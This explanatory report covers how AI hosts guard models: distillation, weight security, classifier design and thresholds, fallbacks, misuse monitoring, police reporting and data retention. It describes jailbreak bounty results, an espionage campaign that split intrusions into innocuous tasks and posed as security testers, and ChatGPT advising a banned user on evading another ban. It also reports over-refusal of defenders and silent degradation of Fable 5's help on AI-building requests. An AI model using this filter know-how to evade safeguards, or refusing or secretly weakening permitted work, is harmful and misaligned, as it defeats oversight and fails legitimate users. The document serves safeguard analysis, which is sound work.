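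The host's filters, account checks and monitoring don't transfer to a distilled model, because they sit outside the original model. Refusals transfer only if the training data includes them, and a distiller can leave them out. Anthropic says companies have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities. It gives the example of Zhipu, which it accuses of distilling cyber abilities from leading American models. If such a company publishes the weights, people the original developer banned can use some of the same abilities without an account.

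It is harder to establish how much the Chinese laboratories gained, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats as the core question about the February report. The American agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, but the number of requests can't show how much it contributed. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 300 million, compared with the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model. Distillation on that scale couldn't replace ordinary training, but it could improve a particular skill, as DeepSeek showed when it used about 800,000 examples from its own R1 model to make much smaller models better at reasoning.

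### Theft, dependence and privacy

All the advantages of hosting depend on keeping the weights from being stolen. A thief who copied them would have the whole model, including abilities that nobody distilling it had thought to ask about, and could run it without filters. Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights* calls the security of frontier systems a critical priority. A developer can require two people to approve any access to the weights and limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. At one gigabit per second, a 350-gigabyte file would take about 47 minutes to copy. At a hundredth of that speed, it would take more than three days, which gives the developer time to notice. Serving a model through several clouds makes theft harder to prevent, because each data centre that runs the model must store and protect the weights.

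Customers depend on one company's decisions. When Fable 5 went out of service in June 2026, honest users lost access too. A host can also change a model without its customers' knowledge. That month, Anthropic announced safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop competing models (quoted in Willison, 2026). It said that it would not tell users when these safeguards limited the model's effectiveness, unlike with its measures against distillation, and that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Although that share is small, a researcher who gets a poor result can't rule out having been affected. Someone who had downloaded the model could keep using the same version and repeat the experiment.

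The host also receives whatever customers send, which may include unreleased source code, patients' medical records or plans for a product that competes with the host's own. Contracts can restrict what the host keeps and who reads it. A hospital or law firm that can't accept this exposure may have to use a weaker model on its own machines.

### Signs that hosting is failing

The clearest warnings of distillation come from comparing accounts:

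- Many accounts send similar prompts at coordinated times, or share payment details. A university class can do the same for a week, so investigators should also check whether the prompts target one valuable skill.
- New accounts reach their maximum usage immediately, or a personal subscription carries as much traffic as a large company. The American agencies recommend monitoring both.
- Traffic from banned accounts reappears under new names or through another cloud within hours, which suggests that the bans are costing the operators very little.
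- A group of accounts switches together to each new model. Many honest customers also try new models on the first day, so the switch means more when the prompts stay the same.

Request logs won't reveal a stolen copy of the model's weights, because its users don't send requests to the host. The theft leaves other traces, such as an unexplained flow of data out of the servers or an employee opening files they don't need.

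## Turning usage rules into content filters

To block requests before its model answers, a host has to turn its written rules into a program that can classify each request in a fraction of a second. "No malware" is clear enough for a customer agreement, but the program also has to handle a student asking how an old virus spread and a company analyzing the malware that infected it. Anthropic intends Claude Fable 5's filters to allow both.

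### Writing down what is in scope

When Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026, Anthropic published the scope of its cybersecurity filters, which sort requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-ins to test security, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
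| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Even the first group includes work that defenders do, such as hiding from security software during a test. Anthropic prohibits this work because help with it benefits attackers far more than defenders. These filters don't cover fraud, cheating in games or web scraping, though separate filters cover some of these.

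The line between the two middle groups depends partly on other companies' products. Finding a flaw is high-risk only while widely available models can't find it, so the same request can become low-risk when a competitor releases a better model. Someone has to keep revising the rules and their examples.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call such a set of rules a constitution. Their example for chemical weapons has a list of harmful topics, such as buying or purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, and a list of harmless ones, such as naming common medicines and explaining high-school chemistry. Without the harmless list in its training, a classifier may flag all chemistry. When the researchers later wanted fewer false positives, they first made the harmless list much longer.

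### From rules to a trained classifier

Developers have few real examples of people seeking chemical weapons, so they generate most of the training data. Sharma and colleagues used a model trained to help with any request. It wrote questions on every topic in both lists, then harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translated and reworded these examples and disguised some with known jailbreak techniques, because a classifier trained only on plain English would miss much of what attackers write. They also had a model invent new attacks and added harmless text from contractors.

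The classifier is itself a language model, usually smaller than the one it protects, with further training on these labelled examples. Classifying a request is fairly simple because the whole text is available from the start. An answer appears a few words at a time, and users don't want to wait for the end, so the answer classifier estimates after each token the probability *p* that the complete answer will be harmful. In training, the penalty for each estimate is −ln *p* if the answer turns out harmful and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. The penalty for an estimate of 90% is 0.11 on a harmful answer and 2.30 on a harmless one, so the classifier learns to give estimates near 0% or 100% only when the text justifies them.

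### Choosing a threshold

A classifier produces a score, and the developer sets the threshold at which the service acts on it. Suppose 100 of a service's one million sessions are harmful, and the developer is choosing between two thresholds.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions stopped | 99 | 90 |
| Harmless sessions blocked | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmless sessions blocked for each harmful one stopped | 505 | 56 |

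The averages in the last row understate how many more harmless sessions a strict threshold blocks for each additional harmful one it stops. Moving from the looser threshold to the strict one stops nine more harmful sessions and blocks 45,000 more harmless ones, or 5,000 for each harmful one. If each wrongful block wastes five minutes, stopping one more harmful session wastes about 417 hours of honest people's time. That is too much to stop one spammer, but well worth it if the session would have helped someone build a biological weapon. A developer should therefore set separate thresholds for different harms.

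In practice, the developer doesn't know how many sessions were harmful. It can estimate false positives by reviewing a sample of blocked requests, but the attacks it missed are mixed in with all the requests it allowed. Sharma and colleagues instead tested many pairs of thresholds for their two classifiers on a collection of jailbreak attempts. They kept the pair that caught the most attempts without exceeding set limits on false positives. One limit was 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

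Under that method, a developer first decides how much inconvenience honest users should bear, then gets as much protection as it can within that limit. With Fable 5, Anthropic gave more weight to protection. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the filters to block a "safety margin" of requests it considered probably harmless, and made this margin much larger than for any earlier model. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin also limits the damage from small jailbreaks, since a trick that gets slightly past the filter may reach only harmless material.

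### Requests, answers and internal activity

The 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers had one classifier for requests and another for answers. A bounty programme tested an early prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of their 113 reports included all ten answers, even at half the detail the model would have given without safeguards. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which made it too strict to use.

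A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, used smaller classifiers trained on a larger number of harmless examples. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts that differed from its training examples, compared with 14% for the model alone. The bounty hunters never attacked this version, so the thousands of hours of testing were done on a different system from the one with the low refusal rate. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

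*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in the earlier system, which checked requests and answers separately. In some harmful exchanges, the request and the answer each look harmless on their own. The paper introduces an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request as the model writes. Testers found it harder to get past, but it needed 50% more computing than the older pair of classifiers.

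A probe reduces the computation needed for filtering by using the numbers a model already produces internally while it works. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. For one mid-sized open model, this would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly eight billion for a small separate classifier.

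A single odd word can make the probe's score jump, so in training the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens. Dangerous answers can also open with harmless sentences, and penalising low scores on those sentences would train the probe to flag ordinary text. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the parts of an answer that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful.

In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to an exchange classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores to decide whether to refuse each of these exchanges. It refuses only about one in 110 of them, so the probe can flag too many exchanges without annoying many users.

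| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is the most convincing result. The evidence for better protection is weaker, because the last row's 5.1 comes from a single serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours. If the final system had been no stronger than the first, testers would have found 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all eight target questions. Experts outside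 the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, though they needed automated tools and substantial effort.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% over a month of real traffic with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. But their rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before they added the exchange classifier and the probe.

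### What follows a hit

The simplest response is to refuse before the model writes anything. If an answer becomes dangerous partway through, the host can stop it there, as long as the software works correctly. During the bounty programme, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. One report appeared to show a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the error.

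Fable 5 usually hands a flagged request to a weaker model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes how this works in Fable 5.2. Requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Claude Opus 4.8, and requests about biology, chemistry or certain work on building advanced AI go to Claude Opus 5. Users see a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until they switch back. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer. The checks cover files, search results and stored memories as well as what the user typed, so a user can be blocked over a document someone else wrote.

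A fallback model reduces the harm from each false positive. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for tasks its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored 15.8% on the whole test. The diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest, so the gap is only a rough measure of what users lose.

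Honest users can also be charged for blocked requests. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has answered, including those in biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It says the areas where it charges have the fewest false positives, but it doesn't count blocked requests in subjects it restricts on purpose, such as virology, as false positives. A virologist can therefore pay for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer.

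At launch, Anthropic also weakened Fable 5's help with some requests about building advanced AI without telling users. Dean W. Ball, an AI policy analyst, called this "shockingly hostile" in a comment quoted in *Behold Mythos!*, and Anthropic soon replaced it with a visible refusal or fallback. Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to learn what the filter catches, but it also leaves honest engineers looking for mistakes in their own work, with no reason to appeal.

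### Why developers also train models to refuse

A model trained to refuse requests doesn't need a second system to do so. If the developer publishes the weights, the refusals remain part of the model, at least until someone retrains it. But because the same weights produce both refusals and answers, a jailbreak that changes how the model behaves can remove the refusals too.

A filter is separate from the main model, so an attacker has to get past both. The developer can also retrain the filter or change its threshold without altering the main model, which is useful when a new attack needs a quick response.

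Sharma and colleagues compared trained refusals with classifiers using a sample of prompts from their bounty programme. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. Training it to refuse reduced this only to about 14%. Adding a request classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an answer classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to trained refusals, because the participants had written these prompts to get past filters and had often softened the questions, which made them less likely to trigger a refusal.

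Trained refusals have improved since then. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% that got past the model's own refusals is still high for an attacker who can keep trying. With eight independent attempts at that rate, the chance of at least one success is about 51%. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also uses classifiers and looks for misuse afterwards.

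OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. This is sensible because it uses evidence beyond the request itself and spares most customers the stricter limits. However, honest people whose accounts OpenAI misjudges pay the same money for a less useful model.

A filter's threshold forces a trade-off between blocking unsafe requests and allowing harmless ones, but better training can sometimes avoid it. OpenAI found that, on difficult requests from real use and from testers, Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. The improvement included cases where the danger came from the wider context rather than an explicit request.

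### Fable 5's filters from June to September

Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with three filters, covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but the Fable 5 filter diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic widened it because it feared that well-resourced attackers would seek help with risky research, and because its models had become better at practical science. For example, they could predict how a genetic change would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

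These filters extended the Constitutional Classifiers work, but the company estimated that they triggered in "less than 5% of sessions", while the January paper had reported refusals of 0.05% of queries. Some of the difference arises because a session can contain many queries. Much of the rest is probably due to broader rules, since the earlier system covered only weapons, while Fable's filters covered most of biology and much of security work, plus a wide safety margin.

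An average across all sessions also doesn't show which users the filters affect most. The testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 with fallback switched on, then recalculated its scores, counting every refusal as a failure. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The filters must therefore have fired on at least 37% of those questions, which come from a standard exam-style test. Fallbacks might interrupt a chemistry student every few minutes but never affect someone drafting contracts.

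Anthropic then revised the filters three times in three months.

| Date | What changed | Effect Anthropic reported | What it still diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | A new cyber filter blocked a reported jailbreak | More false alarms in routine coding and debugging | Most biology, and much security work |
| August | Anthropic rewrote the biology rules and retrained the filter | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Virology, toxicology and molecular design |
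| 1 September | Fable 5.1 could search for software flaws | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in its coding tool, Claude Code | Exploits, penetration testing and scans of compiled programs |

The July filter is the hardest to justify on safety grounds alone. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, saw a copy of the findings and said the prompts supported defensive work. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Under Anthropic's own rules, this was low-risk work inside the safety margin. The new filter, which caused extra interruptions for programmers, probably did more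 to settle the dispute with the US government than to stop attackers.

Before the August update, Anthropic spent several weeks describing harmless biology in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and trained the filter on new examples. Fable 5 could then help people interpret lab results or understand symptoms, and give doctors more support. Anthropic said it had checked that the filter still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. Outsiders can see how much honest users gained, but they can't tell whether attackers also gained, because Anthropic gave no figure for what the filter missed.

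Anthropic described the 60% fall in September as a fall in false positives, but attributed part of it to allowing searches for flaws, which the rules had previously restricted. A more accurate classifier and looser rules both help customers by reducing interruptions, but looser rules don't make the filter better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. To measure how much each contributed, Anthropic could run the old and new classifiers on the same requests under the same rules.

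The revisions did not make Fable suitable for specialists. In its current guidance, Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates even for routine cybersecurity work, and doesn't recommend the Fable models for professional biology or drug development.

### Why dual-use requests resist filtering

More training examples help a classifier only when harmful and harmless requests differ in some way it can learn, so they don't help when a defender and an attacker send the same sentence. For example, a request to encrypt the files on a remote server may come from the server's owner doing ordinary backup work or from an attacker planning extortion. The sender can claim to have permission, but an attacker can make the same claim, so a filter can't safely give it much weight.

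Blocking both people is the safest response, but defenders resent it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* examined 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students protect computer networks. Language models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive words at 2.72 times the rate of neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. The study covered refusals trained into models, but a filter could make the same mistake if many of its examples of harmful requests contained the same words.

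Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, uses the term "safety penalty" for the way model refusals hinder defenders. It advises organisations to record how often models refuse their requests and to plan accordingly. The technology news site CTech raised a similar problem after the break-in at Hugging Face. People responding to an attack have to inspect malware and reconstruct the intruder's commands, which can look almost identical to carrying out the attack. A model may therefore refuse to help when responders most need it, while the intruder may be unaffected because they are using a model without safeguards.

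Developers largely accept the complaint. OpenAI said it expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and warned that they might interrupt work not obviously connected to security. Anthropic says defenders gain more than attackers from finding software flaws, so it now allows users to search for flaws but blocks exploiting them. That works well for someone repairing their own code, but it helps less when a sceptical software maker won't fix a flaw without a working demonstration.

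Biologists have less room for compromise. Anthropic acknowledged that blocking almost all biology would frustrate legitimate researchers, but argued that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model for everyone else. That argument justified a broad filter for a few weeks, but it is a weaker defence of the remaining blocks on virology and drug design. Anthropic blocks those topics as a matter of policy, so a more accurate filter wouldn't lift the restrictions. The company's remedy for these researchers is trusted access, which relies on vetting the user instead of filtering the text.

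A research project may involve dozens of questions that could each appear in a textbook but together form a plan for something dangerous. Lowering a filter's threshold enough to catch those questions would also block ordinary textbook material. A filter can do better if it considers more of the conversation, and OpenAI improved Astra's safeguards to account for context across conversations. An attacker can still spread the work over several accounts or several weeks. Anthropic cited attacks that span many requests when it began keeping business customers' Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so that it could examine together requests that the filter had passed individually.

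## Monitoring use and acting on what it finds

With a month of stored traffic, a provider can look for misuse that doesn't show in any single request. An investigator reading logs can notice that an account asked about a company's login page on Monday, its staff on Tuesday and its databases on Wednesday, or that a dozen accounts with one payment card keep asking for the same thing. But a pattern takes time to form, and by then the model has answered most of the requests in it. Monitoring can therefore cut a campaign short, but it can't prevent the first harm.

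### From log to decision

A host can record each request and answer, along with the time, account, network address and filter score. OpenAI has normally kept API traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Anthropic's consumer rules in 2025 let it keep flagged conversations for up to two years and safety scores for up to seven, so an investigator could see an account's history of flags even after the text was gone.

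Automatic checks then pick out a small share of the traffic. Nobody is waiting for the result, so a monitoring classifier can be larger and slower than one that blocks requests in real time. Other checks rely on lists that outside organisations maintain. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) names a classifier from the child-protection group Thorn and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation among the company's tools for finding child sexual abuse material. Checks can also flag behaviour, such as requests that arrive faster than a person could type them.

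The next step is to group related conversations and accounts. Anthropic published one design, called Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation, instructed to omit names and other identifying details. Clio converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups summaries with similar numbers. A model then writes a title and description for each cluster. Clio drops clusters with too few users, checks the descriptions for private information, and arranges the remaining clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse without opening anyone's chats. In a test on about 20,000 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

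Clio can find abuse that nobody wrote a rule for. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to raise websites' search rankings, which was hard to recognise from individual conversations. It also showed that Anthropic's other classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers' own CVs and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. The minimum cluster size protects privacy but also hides lone attackers, so Clio is better suited to finding coordinated abuse. To ban anyone, investigators have to trace a cluster back to accounts, which removes much of the privacy protection for the people in it. Anthropic allows only a small number of authorised staff to do this.

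A person then reads the flagged material, looks at the account's history and decides what to do.

| Response | When it fits | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The user may have been careless | Some annoyance, or an attacker who now knows to be careful |
| Restriction | The account looks risky but the evidence is thin | An honest customer pays for a worse service |
| Ban | The violation is clear | The customer loses their work, and perhaps a product built on the model |
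| Report to other companies | The operation also uses their services | One error can cost a person several accounts |
| Report to the police | Someone's life may be in danger | Police investigate an innocent person |

The fourth response matters because threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) makes this observation and adds that the activity sometimes involves several AI models. A provider can also warn the intended victims, who may be the only people able to stop an intrusion already under way. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, but lets them decide whether to report most other misuse.

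### Why most flags are wrong

Let *b* be the share of accounts that are malicious, *d* the share of malicious accounts that the system flags, and *f* the share of innocent accounts that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its monitoring system flags 90% of the malicious accounts and 0.1% of the others. A second review then keeps 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

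| Stage | Malicious accounts | Innocent accounts | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the automatic flag | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second review | About 86 | About 100 | 46% |

A system that wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent people still produces more than a hundred false flags for each true one. Catching every malicious account would add only ten true flags. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 9,000 false flags and raise the share of correct flags to about 8%, so a provider with a fixed number of reviewers usually gains more from reducing false alarms.

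Reviewing 10,090 accounts at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one person's working year. Reviewers also need evidence that the classifier didn't have, such as the account's history or the customer's line of work. If they see only the flagged sentence, they will tend to repeat the classifier's mistakes.

After both stages, more than half of the 186 remaining accounts are innocent. A provider might accept that error rate for a temporary restriction with a quick appeal, but the results would be a poor basis for bans and a worse one for reports to the police.

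### An espionage campaign made of ordinary tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A filter was poorly suited to stop it because the operators' software split each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually, and gave them to many copies of Claude. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

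Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, when sustained activity triggered its detection systems. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the campaign, banned accounts as they found them, and notified victims and the authorities. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a handful. It had already stolen data, and there were signs that it had passed its access to other teams.

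Anthropic did not publish a start date, so outsiders can't tell how long the group went unnoticed. This omission is serious because the delay before detection is the best single measure of how well monitoring works. The case still shows that records across sessions can expose an attack whose individual parts look harmless. Once attackers are inside a system, cancelling their account doesn't change a stolen password or remove a back door, so the notices to victims probably prevented more harm at those organisations than the bans did.

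During the ten days, Anthropic also had to choose between banning accounts as it found them and mapping the whole operation first. Early bans would alert the operators, who could then move the rest of it, but waiting would let the thefts continue. Anthropic banned accounts as it went, which seems right when the victims are losing data by the hour.

### What the 2026 reports add

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse after its automated safeguards and investigators identified them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the most notable cases the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of them, a distillation case, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model.

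| Operation | Known duration | What it had done |
|---|---|---|
| A lone French-speaking hacktivist | About a month, on stolen API keys | Got inside at least 14 organisations; took about 140,000 records from one, including people's political opinions |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | About three weeks on one stolen key | Stole more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
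| A network of about 70 fake news sites | Sites registered from mid-2025 | Published at least 8,913 articles, most with little sign of real readers |

The first two operations moved too fast for a daily review to catch them before the damage was done. One ShinyHunters breach went from first access to bulk theft within hours, and in another the attackers used a single stolen token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The fake news network needed much longer to build an audience, and Anthropic removed it before it had one. A provider therefore has more to gain from slow, careful investigation of propaganda than of intrusions. For intrusions, it needs a system that can suspend an account within minutes and a person on duty to correct the system's mistakes.

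When a key is stolen, the records attribute the attacker's requests to the key's owner. The hacktivist rotated several keys to blend in with their owners' traffic. An account with a long, clean history may therefore look safe even after an intruder has taken it over. A sudden change in what a key is used for is a better warning sign than the owner's reputation. Cancelling a suspicious key stops the attacker but may also shut down the owner's product, so the provider should contact the owner at the same time.

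All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped off Anthropic about another operation, a propaganda network in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking user there was using Claude to produce daily material for a local radio station and had also forged government documents. The station was already broadcasting the material on FM when Anthropic removed the account. A tip like this is useful, but it also means the provider's own systems had missed the misuse or had not yet acted on it.

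OpenAI's recent cases mostly concern influence operations. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes how an investigation of AI-generated social media posts led investigators to a fake institute with its own website. The operators had registered the site in February 2025, 18 months before the report. Of 36 sampled articles attributed to the institute's experts, 34 were copied from elsewhere. Most of the posts drew few views, though some related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

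In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors. OpenAI mostly did not see them use it to write campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A propaganda filter would have had little to catch, but the reports described the whole operation to investigators. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the operators' shortcut had "helped get them caught", as quoted in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

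By then, the Russians claimed to have impersonated a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, and a member of the European Parliament responded to Polish coverage of it. OpenAI gave the operation its highest impact rating so far, five on a six-point scale, but warned that the operators also took credit for events they hadn't caused.

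The operators of the Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with real publications. The earliest article OpenAI found dated from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, according to Antoniuk (2026), *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The campaign had therefore run for about 15 months, though they may not have used ChatGPT for all of that time.

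These reports are good evidence that monitoring finds real operations, but weak evidence of how many it misses. The companies choose which cases to publish, and sometimes have a stake in the subject. OpenAI, for example, depends on data centres, and its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* covers accounts, probably Chinese, that blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills. Companies could make their reports much more useful by giving the dates of the first known misuse and the first flag for every case, and stating whether an outsider noticed first.

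### When to tell the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its monitoring detected conversations about violence. After the shooting, the Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some had wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI did not alert them because, it said, the conversations had not met its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

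The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT, as OpenAI later found a second account. According to an investigation covered in MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), the chatbot gave advice on avoiding another ban. In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports the province's allegations that the company failed to warn police after flagging the conversations and never delivered the safety reforms it promised afterwards.

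Whether the decision was reasonable depends on the information the reviewers had in June 2025, not on what emerged later. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to hand over documents related to the shooting, which might help settle the question. OpenAI is challenging the order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

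There is a strong case for reporting more readily. A death can't be undone, and the company may be the only organisation that has seen the warning. Police can also check things that a company can't, such as whether the person owns guns or has made threats before. A ban without a report may make matters worse, because the person moves to another account or service and the company that banned them no longer sees what they write. Requiring a threat to be "imminent" is particularly hard to defend, because people who plan attacks may take months over it, and the requirement can exclude the cases in which police would have the most time to act.

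The first argument against reporting is that few people who threaten violence go on to attack anyone. Suppose that the 186 accounts left after the second review in the earlier example all involved threats of violence, and that one in 100 of the 86 people who had made real threats would attack someone. Reporting all 186 would identify, on average, fewer than one future attacker. The others would include novelists, teenagers showing off, and people frightened by their own thoughts. Some would face armed officers at the door, which can be dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis. If users come to expect this, the people who most need to talk about violent impulses may stop doing so. Police could also miss strong reports among the many weak ones.

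Therapists face a similar decision. In 1976, California's supreme court ruled in *Tarasoff* that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. But a therapist has usually met the patient and can ask more questions, while an AI company may have only a few pages of text from someone whose real name it doesn't know. The company also has users in countries where the police are a danger to the people it might report.

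The better rule would probably drop the requirement that a threat be imminent but keep a demanding standard for credibility. Reviewers could look for a named target, access to weapons, practical preparation and a return to the subject over several days. OpenAI revised its rules in this direction after the shooting, and told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under the new ones. It also helps if reports go to officers trained in assessing threats and state clearly what the company doesn't know. Police can help by telling the company afterwards whether a report was useful, because without that feedback it can't tell whether its threshold is too high or too low.

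Some cases call for a less drastic response than contacting the police. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may notify the parent when its systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. It shares only the information needed to protect the teenager. An adult who lives alone may have no obvious person to notify, but a company can still show them how to reach a crisis line.

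### Thirty days of customers' records

Monitoring depends on keeping text that customers would often prefer the provider to delete. Many businesses had negotiated zero-retention agreements with Anthropic, under which the company would not store their requests or the models' answers. Those agreements still cover older models, but not Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) explains that Anthropic keeps all traffic to these two models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms, and that customers can't opt out.

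Anthropic says that it won't train models on this data or use it for anything except safety, that it logs every time a person looks at it, and that it deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. It wants the data to help it catch attacks spread over many requests, detect new jailbreaks and reduce false positives. The espionage case supports the argument for keeping the data, because investigators needed ten days to map the campaign and could not have done so from deleted text. Stolen keys strengthen the argument further, because if a thief takes a key from a customer with zero retention, there are no stored conversations to show what the thief did.

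The policy mainly burdens customers whose own duties conflict with it, such as law firms and hospitals. They can run a weaker model on their own machines, use an older Claude model, or remove the sensitive parts of a request before sending it. Some may not realise they are affected because, as Forrester points out, a software supplier can switch to a model covered by the policy overnight, before its customers have assessed the change.

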